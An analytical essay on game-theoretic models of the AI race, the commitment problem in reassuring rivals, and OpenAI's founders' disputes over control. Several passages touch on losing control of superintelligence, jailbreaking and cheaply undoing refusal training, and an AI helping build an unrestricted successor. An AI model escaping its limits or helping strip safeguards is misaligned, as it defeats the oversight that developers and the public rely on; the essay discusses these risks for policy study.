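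Fear of disaster can discourage racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies face a risk of disaster whenever AI gets ahead of a safety threshold that advances at a steady rate. The only equilibrium is a race if that risk is low and restraint if it is high. At intermediate levels, either is possible. Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both companies raced and by 10% if both kept pace with safety. Mutual restraint would then be more profitable than a race only if racing carried a disaster risk of more than about 10% a year. Companies that also cared about harm to the public would be easier to slow down.

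A developer that fears for humanity has more reason to be careful, but if it also believes that no other developer can be trusted with superintelligence, it has more reason to win the race.

### When pausing serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, weigh these two motives for a pair of states. Their model has four main variables:

- the capability gap between the states;
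- the winner's advantage W, from 0 to 1, where losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W;
- the cost C of losing control of superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1;
- technological uncertainty σ, which determines how far chance can overcome the capability gap.

Each state either pauses, which removes the risk of catastrophe, or races, which creates a 15% risk if it wins. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, of more than 2,700 people, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. A paused state can still win, so "pausing" here is closer to slow development with every precaution than to giving up.

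Take two equally capable states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause or both race, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to about 82%. The model then gives these values for one of the states:

| What the states do | Value if C = 1 | Value if C = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.13 |
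| It pauses and the rival races | 0.06 | −0.06 |

When C = 1, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets 0.28 instead of the 0.50 it would get if both paused. When C = 2, racing against a rival that has paused is no longer worth the danger, and each state will do whatever it expects its rival to do.

Roussel and colleagues describe four possible outcomes. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, they may both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the follower, seeing a chance to overtake, races. When the states in the example are equal, Preemption holds if C is below about 1.6, Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony if it is higher. If one state is ahead by 0.2, the Trust region disappears. Both states race if C is below about 1.4, only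 the follower races if it is between 1.4 and 3.6, and both pause if it is above 3.6.

The general rule is that a state has reason to keep a mutual pause if

1 + C ≥ W × L × (1 − e^(−B))/0.15,

where L is the state's chance of losing if both pause, B is 0.15/σ, and e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. The less a state thinks it would lose by coming second, the less it has to fear a catastrophe before it will pause. For equal states, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 halves the C at which a mutual pause becomes stable, from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the technological uncertainty has almost the same effect, because cutting corners then does less to secure a win.

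States act on what they believe about C, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost has been rising. They cite open letters by leading researchers, polls, and the safety institutes that governments began to set up in November 2023. The support for pacing the frontier in September 2026 also suggests this. But governments don't necessarily share the researchers' fears. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration and other critics of regulation cite the danger of falling behind competitors.

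States that agree about the danger might still keep racing once a race has begun. If C = 5 in the same example, two racing states can each expect a payoff of −0.33, which is worse than losing to a safe rival. A state that paused alone would expect −0.43, so neither stops. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this kind of situation the "suicide region", in which states keep racing even though they expect a net loss.

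### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

The two columns of the table above match the two main ways of understanding the race. When C = 1, it is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. When C = 2, it is a trust dilemma, also called a coordination game, where each side wants to hold back if the other does. The distinction matters because in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a developer has no reason to hold back even if it is certain that its rival will.

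Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, derive a condition that separates the two. A country that builds AGI first gains A and the other gains B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost K for the added risk. A careful country facing one that accelerates has a chance x of being first, which is less than half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

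(0.5 − x)(A − B) > K,

and a trust dilemma if K is larger. Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, which makes the left side 2. If K = 1, accelerating alone is worth 7 and mutual care only 6, so each country accelerates and both end up with 5. If K = 3, accelerating alone is worth only 5 and mutual care becomes stable. But accelerating remains the best reply to a rival who accelerates, because the cost then falls on both countries anyway.

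Cooperation can be easier when countries choose repeatedly. In another version of the RAND model, they choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and if one cheats, the other can punish it by accelerating from then on. With the numbers above and K = 1, suppose each round is worth 1 to a country if both are careful, 0.5 if both accelerate, and 1.5 if it accelerates alone. Cooperation then lasts only if AGI has less than a 50% chance of arriving in any given round. Countries that expect AGI very soon have little future cooperation to lose, so a forecast like the AI Futures Project's could itself make restraint harder.

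Root (2026) is more pessimistic about the United States and China in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his one-off game, economic growth is highest if both countries cooperate, but in equilibrium both choose sabotage. Adding AGI-based "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes the growing risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that governments might discount those risks because domination by a rival is an immediate danger, whereas the harm from a misaligned AI lies in the future.

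*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race is a trust dilemma under the assumption usually made by those who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. The prospect of such an advantage would give a rival reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Losing control of the system would also be catastrophic, and the sudden progress needed for a decisive advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it. The few people in charge would gain enormous power over their own country. Since a larger military advantage makes the race much more dangerous as well as more rewarding to win, each state should prefer that nobody races.

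Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a game in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their argument requires a lone racer to get 2 and its rival 0, but their printed table swaps these payoffs, which would make holding back best whatever the rival did. With the payoffs their argument requires, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

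That conclusion depends heavily on the gap between 10 and 2. The C = 2 column of the table above is also a trust dilemma, but there a state needs to be about 79% confident that its rival will pause. If C = 5, about 20% is enough. Calling the race a trust dilemma therefore doesn't show that trust will be easy to establish.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example of how a cautious state could still decide to race. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, which leaves a 10% risk of catastrophe. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as a catastrophe. Racing then looks half as dangerous as waiting. Waiting looks safer if an agreement brings the chance that China will build one below 10%.

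The two camps therefore disagree more about how much weight to give the prize and the danger than about the structure of the race. A government that believes in the prize but not in the danger faces a prisoner's dilemma, and one that believes strongly in both faces a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman have a good argument that the two beliefs belong together, but governments may not accept it. A state that takes the danger seriously may also face a rival that does not, and then it can't count on the rival to hold back out of self-interest.

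### What the models leave out

Developers disagree about what is safe, although most of these models assume that everyone agrees about the risk. The most optimistic developer may then decide for everyone, a problem Rendall and colleagues discuss as the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose five careful companies independently assess a dangerous system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%, even though none is reckless or wants to beat the others.

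In the models, each country or company is also a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a government facing an election every four years may prefer what helps it this year to what is best for the country over a decade. A chief executive who wants to slow down may not be able to persuade the company's investors.

In models, the race usually ends when somebody wins, but in reality the loser might build its own superintelligence a few months later. That would add a second risk of disaster and make the first victory less valuable. Abraham and colleagues also mention that a country may benefit from coming second if it can learn from the leader's work. Both possibilities would weaken the motive to race. So would nuclear weapons if, as James Fearon argues, they would protect a state that fell behind. On the other hand, Roussel and colleagues leave out the harm of delay. If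 superhuman AI could cure diseases, pausing would postpone those cures.

A "safe win" may also be less safe than it sounds, since the AI could be obeying a general who is planning a coup. Citizens of the winning country are not among the players, and they could see the victory very differently from the team that achieved it.

Finally, the models assume that a race is under way, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are fully in one yet. They point out that the United States has repeatedly relaxed its controls on exporting advanced chips to China, which is odd for a country trying to win above all else, and that the technology industry does much of the lobbying that promotes the idea of a race. They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea takes hold. In a trust dilemma, a government that believes its rival is racing has reason to race too, even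 if that belief is wrong.

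## Why can well-meaning developers not simply reassure everyone else?

If a mistaken belief can keep a race going, a well-meaning developer might try to end the race by explaining what it plans to do with superhuman AI. But a developer planning to dominate everyone would give the same explanation. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon proved a version of this for states in a dispute. If a state risks nothing by what it says, it will say whatever gets it the best treatment, so its rival learns nothing from its statements. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where officials expected some bluster whether or not Russia meant to fight.

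Proof of a developer's sincerity would help, but it wouldn't be enough, because others might still dislike the future the developer wanted. They might also doubt that it would keep its promises once nobody could enforce them, or that the same people would still be in charge by then.

### Disagreement about a good future

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asked what a superintelligence should do if engineers could make it do exactly what they intended. Most proposals he had heard were short lists of moral principles for programmers to write into the AI. He thought this dangerous, since every generation has moral blind spots, and unfair, since programmers don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. It would also give people a reason to fight over whose principles to use, so one of his aims was to "avoid creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial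 dynamic", meaning the procedure by which the AI first decides what to do.

Yudkowsky's remedy starts from the case of a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this helps him by giving him box B, which he would have asked for if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to do something similar for all living people, by working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act where these improved wishes agreed. The strong, settled wish of 10% of people could outweigh the weak, confused preference of 60%, and preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to combine, the AI would stop instead of guessing.

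Yudkowsky tested the idea by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who wanted Islam to rule the world but were wise enough to fear their own mistakes. To find a safeguard, they ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building a superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he never would. He would accept only advice that he would want them to follow too. So they tell him not to trust his present opinions, to work out what he would think if he were wiser, and to do the same for everyone in the world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. Yudkowsky concluded that he should take this advice himself.

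He then imagined removing every project whose leaders simply wanted to take over the world, and every project too confident to worry about being wrong. He wrote "I honestly don't know" about whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over. He knew of at most one project that was careful enough, so he couldn't say whether two would agree. He guessed that they would admit they didn't know either, and could agree not to care in the meantime.

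That hope depends largely on nobody knowing the result. The imagined terrorists accept the procedure because they expect wiser people to embrace Islam, and the American accepts it because he expects them not to. At least one side will be disappointed. Yudkowsky worried that the programmers would be tempted to interfere if they saw humanity heading for atheism. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the AI alignment website Arbital, presents early agreement as one of the proposal's main attractions. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree on how to measure it, and more easily before the experiment than after. But a group that already expects to be in the minority has less reason to agree.

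Altruistic developers might not want to sign either. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20% of people care much about kindness. The other 80% might then vote to let anyone with a computer create and torture conscious beings, or to exclude the 20%. He saw no way to rule this out that didn't amount to the programmers taking over the world. The most he would allow was an off switch, perhaps held by a "Last Judge" who could look at the result and approve or reject it. A kind developer who expects such a vote has a strong motive to keep control, which gives everyone else a motive to take it away.

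### Who gets a vote, and how large?

In a comment on the Arbital page, a reader objected that people could fight over the procedure. One person might want equal weight for everyone alive, and another for every creature with wishes an AI could extrapolate. A rich person might want weight in proportion to present influence, a traditionalist might include the dead, and a parent of many children might include future generations. None of these seems so obviously right that everyone would settle on it.

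The reader's stronger objection was that equal votes are a poor way to prevent a conflict. They would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people best placed to obstruct the plan. An investor who could have helped decide what the AI does would get one vote in about eight billion. Giving each person enough influence that they have no reason to break away might be a more natural way to keep the peace, but the less powerful majority might find this just as objectionable.

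Superhuman AI might make everyone so rich that people who just want happy, normal lives wouldn't care who controls the weights. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world. Someone can have a comfortable house without taking anything from a stranger, but can end all animal farming only if farmers give way. Altruists have many goals that require others to give way, so they may have more to fight over than selfish people do.

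The page's answer to a selfish majority is to give the project's contributors a yes-or-no vote. The AI would work out their combined wishes, weighted by contribution, and would run humanity's plan only if they approved. This might reassure the project's supporters, but someone would have to decide who contributed and how much, and people could dispute those decisions.

The details of the bargaining method matter too. One method starts from what each side could expect if a randomly chosen participant became dictator. In a note he added in 2023, Yudkowsky conceded Thomas Cederborg's objection to this method. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. If a good future is worth 1 to the others, a random dictator is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them. They would be better off with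 nothing, so the 1% could demand the entire future in return for not torturing them. Yudkowsky added that humans probably shouldn't try to build such a system anyway, even if they had a long time to think.

He had also come to think that the procedure should be left to a later AI, and that the first one should carry out limited tasks while everyone agrees in advance what to do next. That leaves somebody in charge of an immensely powerful AI, and everyone else relying on a promise to hand over power later.

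### The commitment problem

A promise to share power is hard to believe when the person making it will soon be strong enough to break it. Fearon explains how this can lead even rational states into wars that neither wants. Because war is destructive, some peaceful division would always leave both sides better off than fighting. They may fail to reach it because each hides its strength or its willingness to fight. But even if they know everything about each other, they may fail because of a commitment problem, meaning that one side can't bind itself to keep the agreement.

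His simplest illustration is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. A sheriff could enforce an agreement to leave each other alone, but without one, neither can safely trust the other. Repeated dealings can help in some races between AI developers, but they don't help here, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't punish the other for breaking the agreement.

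Superhuman AI could create a related problem. Suppose one state, the rising side, is about to acquire it and a rival, the declining side, is not. Each has a 0.5 chance of winning a war now, but the declining side's chance will be 0.1 if they fight later. The present is worth 1 and the future is worth 10. The winner takes everything still at stake, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whether now or later.

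The declining side can expect 0.5 × 11 − 0.1 = 5.4 from attacking now. To prevent this, the rising side can offer it at most the whole of the present, worth 1. Later, the rising side will have to leave it only what it could expect to get by fighting then, 0.1 × 10 − 0.1 = 0.9. Peace with an unkind winner is therefore worth at most 1.9, so the declining side attacks.

Yet war is worth 5.4 to each side, so both would gain by splitting the total of 11 equally. The rising side would have to give its rival all of the present and 4.5 of the future. But when the time came, 0.9 would be enough to keep the rival from fighting. Both sides can see this in advance, and no court can make the rising side hand over the difference.

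Now suppose the rising side may be kind, and that a kind winner would give its rival half the future, worth 5. If the declining side thinks the chance of kindness is q, it prefers peace when

1 + 5q + 0.9(1 − q) ≥ 5.4,

which means that q must be at least about 85%. Raising the cost of war reduces the trust it needs:

| Cost of war to each side | Value of war now | Peace with an unkind winner | Peace with a kind winner | Confidence in kindness needed for peace |
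|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 6 | 85% |
| 1 | 4.5 | 1 | 6 | 70% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 6 | 30% |
| 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0% |

When war costs 1 or more, the declining side would gain nothing by fighting later, so an unkind winner could leave it no share of the future. At a cost of 4.5, the declining side accepts peace even if it is sure the winner will be unkind.

Good intentions help only if the rival believes in them and they are good by the rival's standards. A developer might sincerely plan to bring democracy and prosperity to everyone, but the leaders of a one-party state could see this as the loss of everything they value. Proof of the developer's sincerity might then make them more willing to attack.

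Fearon points out that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. When the United States fought Iraq over Kuwait in 1991, nobody thought Iraq would invade the United States. On his account, Americans worried that Iraq would control enough oil to dictate terms. The declining side also need not think its rival unusually wicked. In his model, each state knows exactly what the other wants, and the distrust comes from the rising side's opportunity to go back on its word.

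### Why speed matters

The danger is greatest when power shifts quickly. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of conflict that scholars had treated separately. In the example above, suppose the future is an endless series of periods like the present one, each counting slightly less than the one before. If the declining side's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in eight steps of 5 points, the rising side can keep the peace at every step by giving up part of that period's benefits, from nearly all of them at first to about two-thirds by the last step. If the whole fall happens at once, even all of one period's benefits are not nearly enough.

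For very patient rivals, Powell's rule is that the declining side attacks if

(fall in its chance of winning) × (share of the prize that survives a war) > (share that a war destroys).

If a war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake, a fall of more than 25 points is enough. If it would destroy half, no fall is large enough. Nuclear war would probably destroy more than half, which is one reason to doubt that nuclear-armed states would fight over AI. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But sabotage or a cyber attack would usually do much less damage than nuclear war, and a government might think it could keep the conflict from escalating.

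An intelligence explosion would be dangerous under Powell's rule, since one side's power could grow enormously before the two sides had exchanged many concessions. Slower progress would give them time to adjust, even if power eventually shifted just as much.

Powell finds the same mechanism in coups and civil wars. In each, a group that is strong now faces a weaker one that expects to become stronger but can't guarantee how it will then behave. A government could be in the stronger group's position when it faces an AI company. It has police, courts and soldiers now, but may wonder whether it will be able to give the company orders in a few years. The public could reason the same way about both the government and the company.

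Fearon shows that the rising side may gain by giving away or limiting some of its new strength, because it then avoids being attacked. He interprets the old European custom of "compensation", by which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, as an example. For AI, the equivalent might be sharing the technology. The declining side's chances would also worsen less if it could commit itself to fight later rather than give in, and a nuclear arsenal that is sure to survive an attack may partly provide that commitment.

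Other countries could also punish a state that broke its word. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney argues that an agreement needs a large penalty for breaking it, and that such penalties come mainly from the international community, which can cut back trade and military cooperation. He thinks AI makes agreements especially hard to enforce this way because the first state to build superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage. That state might no longer need trading partners or allies, so it would have little to fear from losing them.

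### Intentions that change

Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could overcome these difficulties through restraint, which means showing rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They use the term "trampling" for using an AI advantage to destroy another country's independence. They recommend that policymakers consider restraint out of American self-interest, because a war with a major power would do the United States great harm even if it won. In the Cold War, too, American planners sometimes designed their nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of victory.

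Two problems make reassurance harder here than in ordinary diplomacy. The "power shift problem" is that a country's present behaviour is weak evidence of how it would act if other countries could no longer constrain it. A penalty that looks enormous today might also be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. The "type shift problem" is that a country's aims can change, even if rivals read them correctly now. Voters may elect a different president, and a president may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach. Nobody has ever held this kind of power, so no leader has a record of using it well, and rivals may assume the worst.

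The chance of such a change doesn't have to be large. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival keeps the peace only if

p ≤ c/V,

where p is the chance that a restrained state becomes aggressive, c is the cost of a preventive war to the rival and V is the cost of being trampled. If V is ten times c, the limit is 10%. A 3% chance each year that an aggressive government comes to power would pass that limit in the fourth year, which is one presidential term.

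Companies have the same problem. Boards dismiss chief executives, investors gain influence, and a founder who meant to give power away may decide that nobody else can be trusted with it. Even if a developer proved that all its current staff were honest, it might still not know who would be giving the AI instructions in five years.

### Signals that cost something

Since talk is cheap, states try to prove their intentions by doing something costly. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the state pays and whether its later behaviour affects the bill:

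| Signal | When the state pays | Effect of keeping its word | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now | None | Money spent on mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later | None | Maintaining a base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | It gets some or all of the money back | Assets left with a third party |

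Sunk and instalment costs are poor evidence of restraint. Suppose a preventive war would cost a state 10, and domination would be worth 50 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained state will pay up to 10 to avoid the war, while the aggressive state will pay up to 60 because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to dominate. Any price high enough to deter the aggressive state is therefore too high for the restrained one. Rivals who see a state spend heavily on reassurance learn only that it wants to avoid an attack, which they already knew.

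Tying hands can work because the state is penalized only if it breaks its word. With these numbers, a penalty of 50 or more would restrain even the aggressive state, so rivals wouldn't need to know which kind of state they faced. But such a penalty is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit, and foreign governments might be unable to punish a state with a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since a country might rather be admired as a source of prosperity than rule as a tyrant, but they doubt it would be enough.

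Reducible costs look more promising. The United States could place valuable assets in escrow, where a third party would return them only if the Americans kept their word. But an aggressive state could wait until it got its assets back and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could instead keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control, and use them remotely for as long as it liked. If the United States attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

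A state with overwhelming power might take the chips back by force, but it would have to attack both its victim and the host at the same time. Setting the size of the deposit is harder. A deposit large enough to restrain an aggressive superpower would probably be politically impossible, and one that Congress would accept might soon be small compared with the wealth AI created. Patell and Guest consider increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

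They also discuss automatic punishment, such as a switch that would cut the power to important military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike, meaning an attack intended to prevent or severely limit retaliation. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. The switch would need to be very hard to fool, because an enemy might fake the signs of an American attack to disable American computers. A malfunction could do the same damage.

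### Making domination impossible

The strongest reassurance would be to give up the ability to dominate anyone, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. A country might build AI that lacked certain abilities, such as designing decisive new weapons, or AI that had them but would refuse to use them for domination, no matter who gave the order. Either would solve the commitment problem, because a future government could not break the promise even if it wanted to.

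Nobody yet knows how to build this reliably. Users often find ways to make AI models do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply undo its training to refuse. As models become more generally capable, they may gain dangerous abilities that nobody intended. An AI that won't design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that people turn into weapons. It might also help build a successor without the same limits, unless its developers could make it insist on passing them on.

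To be reassured, rivals would need to confirm that the AI systems they knew about were harmless and that there were no secret ones. Ruling out secret systems could require them to track most of the large computing facilities in the United States. A developer might also fear that inspectors would learn how to build a better model of their own. Fearon describes an earlier case of this tension between reassurance and secrecy. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Japan knew that its army was much better than Russia thought. Proving this might have persuaded Russia to compromise, but revealing its plan to win would have made Japan easier to defeat.

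A foreclosure guarantee could also make AI less safe. Developers want to be able to correct mistakes in an AI's goals, but a guarantee that lasts across many generations of AI must resist changes. The technology behind such a guarantee could lock in bad principles as firmly as good ones.

"Active shields" would apply the idea to weapons. They could fire only after an enemy had attacked, so their owner couldn't use them for a first strike. Locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, although they restrain individuals and not the state. Rivals would have to believe that the shields worked, that they made up a large part of the arsenal, and that nobody was secretly building ordinary weapons. Each side would also want a definition of "attack" that it secretly knew how to fake. Simpler limits may be easier to agree on, such as a missile that disables itself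 in a particular country's airspace, because it only has to detect its location and doesn't have to determine who attacked first.

### Restraint when nobody is sure

For now, the United States could take more modest steps. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how they want their AI to behave. Presidents could appoint officials known for using force cautiously. Congress could demand more say over first strikes and covert action, and more information about secret AI weapons. The wording of such laws would matter. The proposed War Powers Consultation Act of 2014, for example, would have covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. A fast attack with AI weapons might meet neither condition.

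Even these steps could backfire. Patell and Guest warn that rivals might take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that the United States was close to having such weapons. They don't expect any single measure to be enough, but think several together might be.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that states can't trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them, and that American promises of peaceful use would not reassure Russia, for example. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility of building trust deliberately. They accept that restraint would be very hard to demonstrate to a rival that felt sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. But they think it would be much more feasible if the rival were uncertain about this, as is realistic.

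The doubtful government in the earlier example saw a 40% chance that a decisive advantage was possible and a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, or a 20% chance overall. If it would tolerate a 10% chance of being trampled before it attacked, 50% confidence in American restraint would be enough to keep it from attacking. With the same tolerance, a government that was certain the United States would get the advantage would need 90% confidence. Reassurance might also need to last only until the rival caught up.

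By the same calculation, reassurance could become harder with delay. If the doubtful government raised its 40% and 50% estimates to 80% each, it would need to be about 84% confident of American restraint. Impressive results from AI research could raise those estimates within months, but institutions and reputations take years to build, so diplomacy would be easiest before most leaders thought it necessary.

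An American developer can only partly reassure foreign governments by itself. It can write respect for sovereignty into its model's rules and perhaps let inspectors check them. It can't promise that the US government will accept limits on covert action, place chips abroad, or refuse to use a version of the model without those rules. Even a foreign government that trusted the developer would still have to decide whether to trust the US government.

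## Can founders who share a mission agree on who controls the result?

Company founders should find it easier than states to agree on who will control superhuman AI, because courts can enforce their promises to each other and they can write binding rules for their board. OpenAI is the best-documented test. Its founders shared a mission but fell out over control within two years, and Elon Musk's later lawsuit against his former colleagues put their private emails and diary entries before a jury in 2026. Each side picked the documents that helped it, and both had a great deal of money at stake, so what the founders wrote in 2017 is better evidence than what they said about it in court nine years later.

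### A shared fear of Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange. Altman had concluded that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. Since it would happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation.

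OpenAI opened that December as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Its founders included Greg Brockman, now its president, and Ilya Sutskever, who became its chief scientist. Musk gave it about $38 million of the $1 billion he had first pledged, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Emails that OpenAI (2024) published show that Altman planned to require the board's consent before anyone released a technology that might endanger humanity. The plan left open who would decide what a finished AGI should do.

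### The 2017 negotiations

The founders faced that question when they ran short of money. In 2017 they learned from a project to train AI to play the video game Dota 2 that they needed far more computing power than they had expected. Sutskever estimated that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion, but even a small part of that was more than donors were giving. According to OpenAI, everyone including Musk agreed that summer to create a for-profit company, and in September Musk had one registered.

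Musk wanted more than half of the shares, to be chief executive, and to appoint four directors, with the other three founders holding three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 or 16 people, and with 16 directors his four would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He told the jury the same thing, according to PBS, and compared the arrangement to Tesla, where his stake has shrunk from a majority to about 15%.

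The rules he proposed made this promise hard to rely on. Adding a director would have required the consent of all but one of the existing directors, so on a board of seven, any two could have blocked a newcomer. Musk would have appointed four, which would have let him keep his majority for as long as he wanted. Altman testified that Musk was also unwilling to sign a contract to give up control. Altman recalled that when the others asked Musk what would happen if he died, Musk said that maybe he should pass the company on to his children.

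On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman a letter with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They admitted that they had not voiced their worries earlier because they were afraid of losing Musk as a partner. They said the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI, and they accepted that he might mean it, but they feared that he would keep control as AGI came closer, "despite current intent to the contrary". They also disagreed with his argument that their ability to leave was their greatest power. Once the company was on track to build AGI, they reasoned, it would matter much more than any individual, so leaving would no longer stop it.

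Patell and Guest describe this problem of changing intentions between states, but here it arose among four people who knew each other well. Brockman gave the same reason for refusing in his testimony, reported by Piedmont Exedra. He recalled Musk saying that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind shouldn't be the "Dictator of AGI", and said he believed the same about Musk. Altman told the jury that the founders started OpenAI partly because they believed nobody should control AGI alone, "no matter how good their intents are", according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

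Musk answered the letter the same day with "Discussions are over". He refused to fund OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay, saying that otherwise he would be a fool giving them free money to create a start-up. Brockman testified that Musk later said he would resume his donations only if the other founders stayed for two years, agreed not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left, and gave him two more seats on the nonprofit's board. They refused. So Musk's colleagues would not bind themselves to the organisation as he wanted, and he would not bind himself to give up control as they wanted.

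In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and proposed making it part of Tesla. He left the board the next month, saying he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. In 2019 the others created a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns, and Microsoft began to invest in it.

### Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI next lost people who distrusted the way it was run. Seven of its leaders went on to form Anthropic (*OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's research, told Lex Fridman in 2024 that he had not left because of the Microsoft deal. He said that he and his colleagues had their own view of how to build AI safely, and that it was more productive to carry it out with people they trusted than to argue with somebody else's vision. He didn't describe OpenAI's leaders as would-be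 dictators, so Anthropic fits the pattern of 2015 and 2017 only loosely. But its founders similarly concluded that the way to have AI built properly was to build it themselves.

Musk started xAI in March 2023. In a television interview the next month, he said he wanted to offer a third option besides Google and the partnership of OpenAI and Microsoft. His AI would seek the truth above all and try to understand the universe, and he thought such a system would be unlikely to wipe out humans because they are an interesting part of the universe. In August 2026 he still wanted his company to build powerful AI before others did, and gave a reason that Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, found impossible to follow. Less than three weeks later he backed Amodei's call to slow down (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's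 call to slow down*). The two positions are compatible if he would like everyone to slow down but doesn't expect them to.

### The board dismisses Altman

OpenAI's founders had rejected control by one person, and the nonprofit's board was supposed to prevent it. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman. Brockman wrote that evening that Altman had joined a video call at noon with every director except Brockman, and that Sutskever had given him the news. Fortune (2023), citing Bloomberg's anonymous sources, reported that Altman and Sutskever had disagreed about how quickly to sell AI products and how to reduce their potential harm to the public.

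The testimony in 2026 was more about trust. Former directors said they had removed Altman for a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Altman told the jury he believed he was trustworthy. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt acknowledged that the company had needed to address problems but suggested they were not about safety.

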